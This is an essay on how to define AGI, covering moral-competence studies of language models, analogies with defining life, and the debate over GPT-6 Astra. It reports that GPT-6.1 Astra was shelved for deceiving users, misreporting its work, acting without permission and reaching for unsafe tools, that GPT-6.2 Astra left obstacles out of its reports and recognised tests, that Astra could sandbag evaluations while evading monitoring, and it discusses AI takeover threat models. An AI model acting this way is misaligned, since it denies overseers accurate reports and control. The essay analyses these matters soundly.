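Some evidence suggests that people can know right from wrong without caring about it. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Maaike Cima and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to offenders with psychopathy, other offenders and people with no criminal record. The offenders with psychopathy made much the same judgements as the others. In an earlier study by the psychologist James Blair, offenders with psychopathy had trouble distinguishing moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention,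 such as talking in class. This suggested a problem with understanding, but the offenders may have called everything seriously wrong to make a good impression. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) reduced this incentive by telling offenders how many acts on a list were moral wrongs. Offenders' overall psychopathy scores then did not predict how well they sorted the acts.

Few people would deny that the barrister is generally intelligent. If she is, general intelligence doesn't require caring about moral reasons or behaving well.

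A follower of Kant might reply that the barrister does not really understand the word "wrong". Perhaps she uses it as a colour-blind person uses "red", correctly but by relying on what others say. That may be true, but she can still be generally intelligent, just as a colour-blind person can.

The opposite case is a kind man who always treats people well but can't explain why cruelty is wrong. He has the motives and behaviour that the barrister lacks, but he would do badly in a test of moral reasoning.

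### "Safe by definition"

An author could still decide that an AGI must reliably act on sound moral reasons. Under that definition, a machine that runs companies, designs medicines and writes novels better than any human is not AGI if it poisons a city's water supply when this suits its goals. The same is true of any other machine that does such a thing, because doing it shows that the machine does not reliably act on sound moral reasons.

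If a machine had to be ethical to count as AGI, "AGI is ethical" would be true by definition, though AGI could still be unsafe, because a well-meaning machine can cause a disaster by mistake. The definition would not make any machine safer, because people would still have to find out whether a particular machine would, for example, poison their water before they could call it AGI.

The definition could also mislead people. A company might show that its system outperforms experts at every kind of work and announce that it has built AGI. People who knew the ethical definition might assume that the company had also tested the system's ethics. If the system later caused a catastrophe, the company could reply that it must not have been AGI. By that reasoning, catastrophes could never disprove the claim that no AGI has deliberately harmed anyone.

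The phrase "ethical AGI" already expresses the ideal of an AGI that is good, so AGI itself doesn't need to be defined as an ideal, even if the author may reply that developers should aim for something good. Keeping "ethical" separate from "AGI" also lets people ask whether a particular AGI is ethical, which would be a pointless question if every AGI were ethical by definition.

A weaker condition, which avoids most of these problems, requires an AGI to be able to reason about ethics, whether or not it acts on its conclusions. The barrister meets this condition, and so might the machine that poisons the water. The condition fits the argument that a general intelligence should be able to handle moral problems, and testers can assess it without predicting everything a system will do.

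But a machine could meet the weaker condition and still behave unethically. It might write an excellent essay on why poisoning people is wrong and still poison someone. Its understanding of ethics might even make it more dangerous, by helping it predict what people would object to and work out how to reassure them.

The weaker condition may also be redundant. If the rationality condition requires sound reasoning on every subject, it already covers ethics. Ethical reasoning would still be worth testing, but it would not be a separate part of the definition.

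### Moral answers and moral competence

Moor suggested two ways to test a machine's moral reasoning. Testers could compare its decisions with people's judgements or ask it to justify its decisions. He preferred justifications, because reasonable people can disagree about the right decision. He thought that if a robot's justifications were as persuasive as those of people who make good ethical decisions, that would be evidence of its competence in that area.

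Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) ran a test of roughly this kind in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. They took 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the *New York Times*, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write its own advice on each. On average, the 900 Americans who rated the advice found GPT-4o's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

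This result is striking for a model that OpenAI has long since surpassed, but it measures how people perceive moral advice. Most participants were presumably not experts in ethics, and good writing can make an argument seem better than it is. Language models learn from enormous amounts of persuasive writing, so persuasiveness is weaker evidence of competence in them than it would have been in the robots Moor had in mind.

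In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its answers are morally appropriate, and it is competent if it gives those answers because of the considerations that make them appropriate. They recommend testing models on unfamiliar cases that resemble familiar ones only on the surface. In one example, a man donates sperm to his son so that the son can have a child. A model that relied on surface similarities might wrongly reject this as incest. A competent model would identify more relevant concerns, such as the man being both the child's grandfather and its biological father.

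Daniel Kilov and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared six language models with ordinary people and professional philosophers on several parts of moral reasoning, including noticing the morally relevant facts, giving them suitable weight and recognising when more information was needed. In the first experiment, which used short moral stories like those common in earlier research, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. In the second, which hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people.

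The difference matters because real situations, unlike short moral stories, don't single out the ethical problem. A manager reading a long report about a factory has to notice for herself that one paragraph describes a danger to the workers. A model that reasons well only after someone has pointed out that paragraph has just part of the ability the definition seems to require.

Another way to test competence is to change something that should not matter, such as the wording of a question. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that most of the models tested tended to answer "no", so they could give opposite advice about the same dilemma when the question was reworded. People did not show this bias. A model whose advice changes with the wording is not basing it on moral considerations alone, even if its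 explanation sounds good.

Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues (2025) scored models' moral reasoning itself. Their test, *MoReBench*, contains 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria that experts consider important, such as identifying a particular consideration or avoiding a harmful recommendation. Models' scores on mathematics, programming and science tests did not predict their scores on *MoReBench*. This is a practical reason to test moral reasoning separately, even if it is part of rationality in theory.

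All four studies of language models tested systems that developers have since replaced, so their scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now. Their methods are more useful because they show that a system can give impressive moral answers in one format and fail when the format changes. This is a reason to test competence in several ways before deciding that a system meets the condition.

### Whose ethics sets the standard

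Each of these tests needs a standard of good moral reasoning. Dillion and colleagues relied on the opinions of Americans, and Chiu and colleagues on experts. Definitions of AGI already involve value judgements, but an ethical condition makes people's moral disagreements part of the test.

If an AGI must give the ethical answers that most people in a country accept, the same machine could be AGI in one country and not in another. For example, suppose a doctor discovers that an elderly patient is dying, and his family asks her not to tell him. In some countries most people would expect her to tell him anyway, and in others they would expect her to respect the family's wishes. A machine could also stop being AGI when public opinion changed. A machine that condemned slavery would have failed this test in many past societies.

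Having experts judge the machine would not remove the difficulty, because moral philosophers also disagree. A committee of utilitarians, who judge actions by how much they benefit or harm everyone affected, might reject a machine that refused to kill one innocent person to save five. Other philosophers might reject a machine that agreed to do it.

A list of rules would have its own problems. Moor discusses Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or allow one to come to harm through inaction. A robot that followed this law literally might abandon its owner to rescue strangers around the world, or stop its owner from doing anything risky.

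The most promising standard is the quality of a system's reasoning, not its conclusion. A system could pass if it got the facts right, considered everyone affected, applied its principles consistently and responded to objections. People with different moral views could accept much of this, but they might still disagree about whether animals or future generations count among those affected. A system could also reason carefully to a conclusion that nearly everyone finds appalling, and failing it for that reason would mean judging the conclusion as well as the reasoning.

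Even perfect moral reasoning would not give a machine the authority to decide. Moor gives the example of a robot competent to choose a person's next meal, though that person may justifiably want to choose it herself.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October that was better than its predecessor at complex tasks but behaved worse in some respects. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less prone to "laziness" but did not quite meet the company's standards for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*.

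CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* gives further details from the *Wall Street Journal*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

These faults may be related to the model's strengths. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but an agent that never gives up may treat a missing permission as another obstacle. Improving a system's operational autonomy could therefore make its behaviour worse unless its developers also teach it when to stop.

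The case is awkward for a definition of AGI that requires ethical behaviour. When OpenAI released the earlier GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Suppose he was right and GPT-6 Astra only just met the ethical condition. GPT-6.1 Astra might then not have been AGI, even though it was more capable. It seems more natural to call it a more capable system that OpenAI had good reason not to release.

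However, the case is not direct evidence about ethical reasoning. CNA describes alignment tests as assessing whether a system follows human intent, which is different from being ethical. A model that refused to help its user defraud pensioners would be acting ethically but against the user's intent. The two overlap here, because misleading people about one's work is usually also a moral failing. Even so, GPT-6.1 Astra might have been able to explain why it should have been honest.

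Greater capability can come with better behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as both more capable and better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. The two comparisons fit the idea that capability and behaviour can vary separately, but they can't establish Bostrom's much broader thesis because they come from one company, which deliberately trains its models to behave well.

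Good test results also leave a model's motives uncertain. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that GPT-6 Astra could have passed many of the published tests even if it was only pretending to be aligned. The landlord who fears a lawsuit presents the same problem, since he behaves like an honest man while someone is checking. OpenAI's own tests give the objection some weight, because Astra could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without detection when testers instructed it to evade monitoring. This shows that Astra can deceive under instruction, but not that it was deceiving anyone in the other tests.

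OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. According to OpenAI's account of its safety tests, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, explains that the company still can't fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during model development, so it trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

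## Where the comparison with life holds and where it fails

Biology has done well without an agreed definition of life, which suggests another defence of the four-property definition of AGI. A supporter might argue as follows:

1. Life resists a one-line definition.
2. Biologists manage with a list of traits.
3. AGI is like life in the relevant ways.
4. Therefore, a list of traits will also serve for AGI.

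Life is hard to define in one line. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are perhaps thousands of competing definitions, and no consensus is in sight. One reason is that researchers disagree about whether a definition should cover cases such as viruses, prions (misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold) and the hypothetical forerunners of the first cells. A list of traits doesn't avoid this disagreement, because its author also has to decide which cases it should fit.

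Biologists manage mainly because their work seldom depends on borderline cases, so the claim that they manage with a list is only half true. Someone who studies frogs never consults a list to find out whether frogs are alive, and some biologists doubt that a definition would change anything they do. When the answer does matter, people may not choose a list. Physicians argued for decades about when a person counts as dead, then adopted the death of the whole brain as their criterion. They chose it because irreversibility mattered most for their purposes, not because they had discovered something about dying. Disputes about AGI are more like that one than like the study of frogs, since people usually argue about the term when they disagree about a borderline system.

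### A sample of one

Like life, AGI has borderline cases, and these often involve outside help. *2006* (2007), an essay on the history and future of AI, points out that cars would count as alive under most definitions from artificial-life researchers, because they multiply and evolve. Cars need factories and workers to do so, but animals also depend on other organisms, including their mothers and the bacteria inside them. An embryo, unlike a car, does much of its own building, but viruses also leave most of the work to others, so it is not obvious how much help something can receive and still count as alive. The same problem arises for AGI when an AI system relies on a search engine, stored notes and a person who checks its plans.

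Each subject also depends on a single example, life on Earth in one case and human intelligence in the other. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* objects to lists of life's properties because nothing shows that traits found on Earth are essential to life. The astronomer Carl Sagan called a similar bias towards Earth's biochemistry "Earth chauvinism".

People who study intelligence disagree about whether general intelligence requires a body. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesises that it does, partly because the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. But those examples are also made of cells, and few people would conclude that general intelligence requires cells. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) accepts that understanding human intelligence requires considering the body, but argues that the general notion of intelligence should not depend on having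 a particular kind of body, or any body.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) applies similar reasoning to traits on the four-property list. It treats consciousness, emotion and the ability to create new goals as features of humans, not of intelligence. If that is right, an AGI needs neither autonomy in setting goals nor conscious self-awareness. However, the paper assumes from the start that any agent is intelligent if it has motivation, predictive power, an understanding of causality and the ability to learn from experience. A different starting list could lead to the opposite conclusion.

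*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) proposes a test for separating essential traits from human ones. A trait is kept only if a system without it could not learn and use skills in some significant class of subjects. Evidence for the trait must also come from at least two independent traditions among AI research, anthropology, law and economics. By the first requirement, an AGI probably needs a self-model but not the capacity for embarrassment.

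Requiring two traditions to agree on a trait is less of a safeguard than it appears, because anthropology, law and economics all study people and could agree simply because they describe the same species. Bakshi's test also needs a prior definition of general intelligence, roughly the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain. The resulting list describes what it takes to satisfy that definition, but the argument from analogy requires the list to replace it.

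Human beings may not be a good example of generality. *The Relativity of AGI* argues that human competence is adapted to a narrow range of ecological and cultural tasks. People recognise a friend's face at a glance but struggle to multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads. A list of traits based on human beings could therefore include some that suit human life and omit others that a more general mind would have.

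### Building to the list

Biologists can check a list of traits that define life against millions of species that everyone considers alive. If the list excluded oaks, they would change it. There is no agreed example of AGI, so if a list excludes a particular machine, the list's supporters can simply say that the machine is not AGI. Human beings can show that a trait is unnecessary for general intelligence. A paralysed lawyer, for example, shows that physical independence is unnecessary. But human beings are a poorer guide to which traits are sufficient in a machine. A person who can discuss a novel intelligently can usually also remember the conversation the next day, but a machine may have the first ability without the second.

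The comparison also fails because engineers who know a list of traits that define general intelligence can add them to a system one at a time. Organisms did not evolve to meet a definition of life, so an explorer who found something on another planet that grew, metabolised and healed its wounds could reasonably suspect that it was alive.

Besides running mirror tests, Alavi and colleagues looked for a counterpart to biological self-maintenance in a neural network. They corrupted some of its training data and added a mechanism that used the network's confidence to reject suspicious examples. The mechanism could quarantine all the corrupted data, but the network performed worse when the mechanism was too aggressive. They compare this to an immune system, which has to balance vigilance against its drawbacks. But spam filters also reject suspicious material, and this isn't considered a sign of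 life.

A company could treat the four-property list in the same way. It could add one program that attaches a confidence score to every answer, another that writes moral justifications, and a timer that starts the system each morning. Reynolds expects similar behaviour if regulators set a single threshold for an AGI score. Developers would train on material resembling the test, add tools that raise the score, and aim for adequate results everywhere. He proposes announcing the kinds of test in advance, choosing the particular tests at random, and revealing how they were chosen only afterwards. This would make cheating harder, but it can't show that the list contains the right traits.

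A list of criteria for life is also purely descriptive. The plague bacterium is as alive as a dog, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing the existence of life with its value. If a biologist added "harmless" to the list to exclude the plague bacterium, she would be recommending a kind of life instead of describing life. Adding "ethical" to a list for AGI likewise recommends a kind of AGI if the word means that the system behaves well, but the list remains descriptive if the word means only that the system can reason about ethics.

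### Boyd's property clusters

Some lists work well even though no item on them is essential. In the late 1980s the philosopher Richard Boyd proposed an explanation, which philosophers call the homeostatic property cluster theory. It has three parts:

- Members of a kind tend to share certain properties.
- Causal mechanisms keep those properties together.
- A member can lack some of the properties, and the kind can have fuzzy boundaries.

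Tigers tend to have stripes, sharp teeth and four legs because they inherit similar genes, develop in similar ways and breed with each other. A white tiger that has lost a leg is still a tiger, because the same processes produced it. These processes also mean that someone who sees only a tiger's head can guess what the rest looks like. No such process links being blue, being square and being owned by a dentist, so knowing that something is blue and square is no reason to expect that a dentist owns it.

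Boyd's clusters differ from family resemblance in requiring a common cause, a contrast the philosopher Ian Hacking drew in *On Boyd* (1991). This requirement also explains why a mule counts as alive. A mule grows, heals and digests by the same processes as a horse, and those processes explain most of the traits on the textbook list.

Other philosophers dispute the theory's scope. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, say it is becoming the received view but object that it neglects many kinds that scientists use. Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, argues that it explains how some natural kinds exist, not what makes something a natural kind. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, emphasizes whether properties reliably occur together, whatever the cause. On either Boyd's view or Slater's, a supporter of the four-property list would have to show that the four properties reliably occur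 together.

Reynolds applies Boyd's theory to intelligence. In people, reasoning, memory and perception support each other. If stress weakens someone's working memory, for instance, she may cope by concentrating harder or relying on what she already knows. Reynolds therefore wants to test whether a machine's abilities last, as well as whether it has them. He proposes three measures, each from 0 to 1:

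- Profile stability (P): whether the system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses when testers change the conditions, for example by removing its tools.
- Durable learning (L): how much of a newly taught item the system retains after one, three and seven days, in fresh sessions without notes.
- Error correction (C): whether repeated attempts with feedback reduce its mistakes.

He combines them with a geometric mean:

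Stability = (P × L × C)^(1/3)

A system that scores 0.9 for profile stability, 0.2 for durable learning and 0.9 for error correction gets a combined score of about 0.55, whereas the ordinary mean would be 0.67. The measures could expose traits that a developer has added on rather than built into the system. In an invented example, one system's retrieval score falls from 80 per cent to 20 when testers remove the text it relied on. Another's falls only from 80 to 65 when it loses its database, which suggests that the database supplemented a real ability.

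Reynolds has not yet tried the measures on real models. The measures also show only whether abilities last, not whether they sustain each other. To test this, he suggests weakening one ability and observing the others. He predicts, for example, that models that retain little of what they learn will lose more of their reasoning performance after three days than models that retain it well.

### Whether the four properties cluster

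Reynolds considers cognitive abilities, not the four properties on the AGI list. In most healthy adults, those four properties occur together and share causes in brain development and upbringing. The table compares less typical cases, using fairly undemanding definitions of the properties. Self-awareness, for example, means having and using information about oneself.

| Case | Rationality | Autonomy | Self-awareness | Ethical reasoning | Generally intelligent? |
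|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Only at chess | Partial: it chooses moves but not its goal | Barely: it tracks the time left on its clock | No | No |
| Language-model agent | Partial: broad but inconsistent | Partial: it can finish long tasks, but people set them | Partial: it makes some accurate reports about itself and misses much | Partial: it gives good reasons but can overlook relevant facts | Disputed |
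| Newborn | Not yet | Partial: it wants milk but can't fetch any | Disputed: it may have some sense of its own body | No | Not yet |
| Paralysed adult | Yes | Yes in thought, though she needs help to act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adult with psychopathy | Yes, unless reason requires caring about morality | Yes | Yes | Yes, though he may not care about the answer | Yes |
| Ant colony | Disputed: it solves problems, but no ant draws the conclusion | Yes: nobody directs it | Disputed: it responds to its own needs without any central record of them | No | No |

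The two adults have all four properties only because the standard for each is low, and the same standards bring the language-model agent close to qualifying. Stricter standards for autonomy or ethical reasoning could exclude the adults too, so someone who wanted to exclude only the agent would do better to require more consistent reasoning or better self-monitoring.

A newborn has almost none of the listed abilities but can learn languages, trades and morals that nobody has yet thought of. The definition therefore depends heavily on whether an AGI must already have these abilities or only be able to learn them. A machine that started with no abilities but could learn any subject in a week would at first fail the four-property definition.

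The ant colony is a borderline case for life as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, colonies of social insects are perhaps the strongest candidates for living things above the level of the organism, although a colony is less integrated than any of its ants. An ant colony is autonomous but has no ethics or obvious rationality. Simpler organisms also solve surprisingly hard problems. In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) describes bees that handle numerical tasks through a particular way of flying past their targets, apparently without a concept of number, and a slime mould that tackled a very difficult mathematical problem by changing shape in response to light. He concludes that evolution produced agency long before intelligence.

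Engineers can separate the properties even more freely, because nothing in a computer's design forces them together the way human development does. One program can rate outcomes as good or bad without acting, another can choose actions according to someone else's ratings, and a third can run continuously without preferring anything.

Training on human writing might be a common cause of the four properties in language models. People write proofs, plans, diaries and moral arguments, so a model that learns to predict all of these could acquire some version of every property. But the *MoReBench* results and the case of GPT-6.1 Astra don't support a tight link between the properties, because neither moral reasoning nor honesty reliably accompanied other skills. At present the four properties look more like separate abilities that humans happen to combine than like traits that reliably occur together,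 as a tiger's do.

### Whether they will converge

A defender of the list can reply that only limited or unusual systems have some of the properties without the others. Sharks and dolphins are not closely related, but both evolved streamlined bodies because they have to move quickly through water. Difficult tasks might similarly lead very capable machines to develop the same four properties. For example, a machine that spent a year building a hospital would have to reason about many subjects, work without constant instructions, keep track of its own mistakes and anticipate moral objections to its plans.

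This is a plausible reason to expect rationality, operational autonomy, a self-model and some skill at ethical reasoning in such a machine. The independent researcher Dan Bruiger goes further in *WHAT IS INTELLIGENCE IN THE CONTEXT OF AGI?* (2021), suggesting that the autonomy and generality people want from AGI may be possible only in an artificial organism with purposes of its own. He thinks a machine that can pursue any goal but has none of its own may be a contradiction in terms.

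Convergence of this kind would not make AGI ethical. Bruiger expects an artificial organism to serve its own interests, which might not overlap with human ones. If he is right, greater capability would bring goal autonomy but might make good behaviour less likely. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives a more general reason to doubt that greater capability would make AGI ethical.

Even if every sufficiently capable machine turned out to have all four properties, that would not show that all four belong in the definition. All known cells use DNA, but biologists can imagine living things that don't. People could identify AGI by capability alone and report the four properties as a discovery about it. The list would also be least useful for systems near the boundary of AGI, where people would most need a definition but the properties might not yet appear together.

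### Intelligence as the ability to survive

Some writers would define intelligence by life itself rather than compare the two. Bruiger argues that any meaningful concept of intelligence must be biological, because people formed the concept from experience with organisms. He says that intelligence in this biological sense is the ability to survive, so all living things are intelligent. In his view, a tool has only the intelligence of whoever designed or used it. Like Jaeger, he connects intelligence to self-production, and he argues that things matter to an organism because it could die.

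The definition is too broad to identify general intelligence, because bacteria survive very well. Bruiger himself notes that every living species is smart enough for its current niche. He associates general intelligence with unstable conditions, where automatic responses to particular situations stop working. This idea is helpful for understanding how general intelligence might evolve, but it distinguishes people from bacteria by their flexibility rather than their survival.

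Bruiger's claim about tools is also hard to accept. A chess engine can beat everyone who worked on it, so its skill at chess can't simply be theirs. Bruiger can reply that the goal of winning still belongs to the programmers. He argues similarly that birds and aeroplanes have more in common than aerodynamics, because both serve a creature's wish to get somewhere. But an aeroplane serves its passengers' wish, and people still say that it flies. By the same reasoning, a machine could be intelligent while serving only human goals.

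Bruiger's remarks on training have the same weakness. He argues that rewards work on an animal because it already has needs, but make no difference to a machine that values nothing. Yet training with rewards changes a program's behaviour whether or not anything matters to it. His argument is therefore more convincing as an account of having interests than of being intelligent.

### Hossaini's criteria for agency

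Hossaini also draws on biology, but he separates agency from intelligence. He combines two definitions by the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman to get three physical criteria for an autonomous agent:

- It captures energy from its surroundings.
- It produces the compounds that its own metabolism needs.
- It can reproduce.

Bacteria meet these criteria, but viruses do not, because a virus is inert outside a cell. A solar-powered lawnmower captures energy but doesn't make its own parts or other lawnmowers. Hossaini worries that machines able to do all three might spread like an invasive species without being intelligent. He recommends engineering standards that stop machines from taking energy directly from their environment, and energy audits of digital systems to detect agents that nobody meant to create.

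These criteria are easier to test than "self-aware" and "ethical" because engineers can measure energy use and count copies. They may still miss some of the danger. A program that copied itself onto other people's computers would use electricity those people had already paid for, so a ban on harvesting energy would not stop it. An audit might reveal the extra consumption, but only if it stood out from ordinary use.

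Hossaini's criteria would make a poor definition of AGI, though he doesn't intend them as one. A self-copying machine no more intelligent than a bacterium would meet them, while a machine that could do every human job would not if people supplied its power and parts. The criteria show that the traits of life can be useful for judging one kind of risk, even if those traits are a poor guide to intelligence.

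### Cotra's self-sufficient AI population

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI, applies the traits of life to a whole population. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she proposed "a completely self-sufficient AI population" as a clearer milestone than AGI, a term she tries to avoid. The population would include AI systems, the chips they run on, and the robots and industry needed to maintain everything. It would be self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

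To survive, the AIs would have to repair power stations and replace worn-out machines. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from the wafers and build data centres. Eventually they would run short of some materials and have to invent substitutes. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years of her post, and more likely than not within ten.

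She chose the milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AIs that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. But she warns against waiting for the milestone, because AIs might take control while still relying on people for physical work, or might persuade or force people to build what they needed.

Cotra's milestone depends on deployment, whereas *Levels of AGI* requires only that a system have the ability. If AIs could run a power station but people continued to do it, the AI population might not survive without those people. Cotra considers the dependence on deployment an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years. She may be underestimating the delay for mines and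 power stations, which take years to build, although she suggests that AI companies could take over parts of the supply chain themselves.

The milestone also has borderline cases. Cotra expects a period when AIs do most of the research and many robots are working, but people still do a few jobs and nobody knows whether those people could be replaced. Testing this would require removing every human being, whereas a biologist can test whether an old seed is alive by planting it.

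Applying the criterion to a population avoids the problem of the mule, since an individual AI needn't be able to copy itself. It also separates the milestone from AGI. A population of specialised machines could be self-sufficient even if none of them was generally intelligent, much as an ant colony can do things that no single ant can. A machine that understood every subject would still not be self-sufficient if people ran the power stations it relied on.

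## What depends on the definition chosen

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within a week, some people had called it AGI, others had denied that it was, and the nonprofit behind its best-known test had declined to make the claim. They disagreed about both how reliable the model was and what would count as AGI.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Much of the dispute concerned ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

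The set-ups differ in what the model keeps between moves. With ARC Prize's standard software, or "harness", the model keeps only the notes it writes. The second harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
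| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but effort made little difference once the model could keep its reasoning. OpenAI had argued for these features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard harness. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent.

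Which score Astra should get depends on what counts as the system. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a test that deletes a model's reasoning after each move imposes a handicap that human players don't have. But ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness too, and Astra falls well short of that.

### The verdicts on Astra

Greg Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he did not define the term at the launch. Earlier in the year, he had described AGI as able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, though with uneven ability (R&D World, *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*). OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*).

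Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that he gave no specific definition or further evidence. In March he had said that AGI already existed, by the standard of an AI agent that creates an app briefly worth a billion dollars, but he conceded that 100,000 such agents had no chance of building Nvidia. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that Huang also said OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's units. He has a commercial interest in the announcement, so, though that doesn't make it false.

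ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. This is good evidence of efficient learning, but only in games with fixed rules and closed goals. ARC Prize therefore says it is "not claiming that it is AGI".

Gary Marcus's first verdict, published on launch day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), was that the model was a genuine advance but not proof of AGI, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust its abilities were. His standard is a list of ten tasks from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The tasks range from learning almost any new video game within hours to making Nobel-calibre discoveries. According to the AGI Society, both men would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Marcus thought Astra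 might manage one or two.

Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of these tasks look more like superintelligence. It sets a lower threshold and concludes that AGI has arrived but is "just barely competent".

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether GPT-6 Astra meets this definition is still open. It completed 72.6 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, but only 41.4 per cent in AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step workflows. Neither result compares it with human workers across the economy. OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

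Whether a new model counts as progress towards AGI can also depend on the definition. thezvi, in *AI #197*, judged that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra has the intelligence but took steps back on many forms of usefulness. If so, it could be closer to AGI under a definition that tests reasoning but further away under one that tests useful work.

### What the four properties would add

Someone applying the four-property definition to Astra would need evidence that these tests don't provide.

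| Property | Some evidence about Astra | What someone would still have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality | It builds working models of unfamiliar games | Whether it reasons as well when goals are vague and rules change |
| Autonomy | It completes most OSWorld 2.0 tasks | Whether it can set its own goals, if the definition requires this |
| Self-awareness | Its notes in one game track its position, what it carries and which way it faces | Whether it knows when it is likely to fail |
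| Ethical reasoning | OpenAI took care to teach it to stay within what the user intended | Whether it notices morally relevant facts and weighs them well |

ARC-AGI-3 tests "goal-setting", but the designers fix the goal of each game and the model only has to discover it, which is different from goal autonomy. The notes about position are a very limited self-model, since they describe a piece in a game. On ethics, Axios reports that OpenAI research executive Amelia Glaese told reporters about the training on users' intentions, but a user may intend something wrong.

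Astra might already qualify as AGI if the bar for each of the four properties is low. If self-awareness means subjective experience, nobody could tell whether it does. Applying the four-property definition therefore requires choosing a version of each property and testing for it.

### The argument in *Nature*

Months before Astra, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, with Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen, argued in *Nature* that existing language models already had general intelligence. They began with a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They then asked which further demands people make of machines but not of each other.

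Chen and colleagues conclude that general intelligence does not require:

- perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either
- human-like mental processes
- abilities beyond those of humans
- a body, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence
- autonomy, since an oracle that only answered questions could be intelligent
- fast learning, since a chess master who needed ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who needed one

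According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they also answer the objection that language models lack a sense of self. Ethics comes up mainly as a reason for care. Danks says AI should have "ethics and safety baked in", which is advice to developers, not a condition for intelligence.

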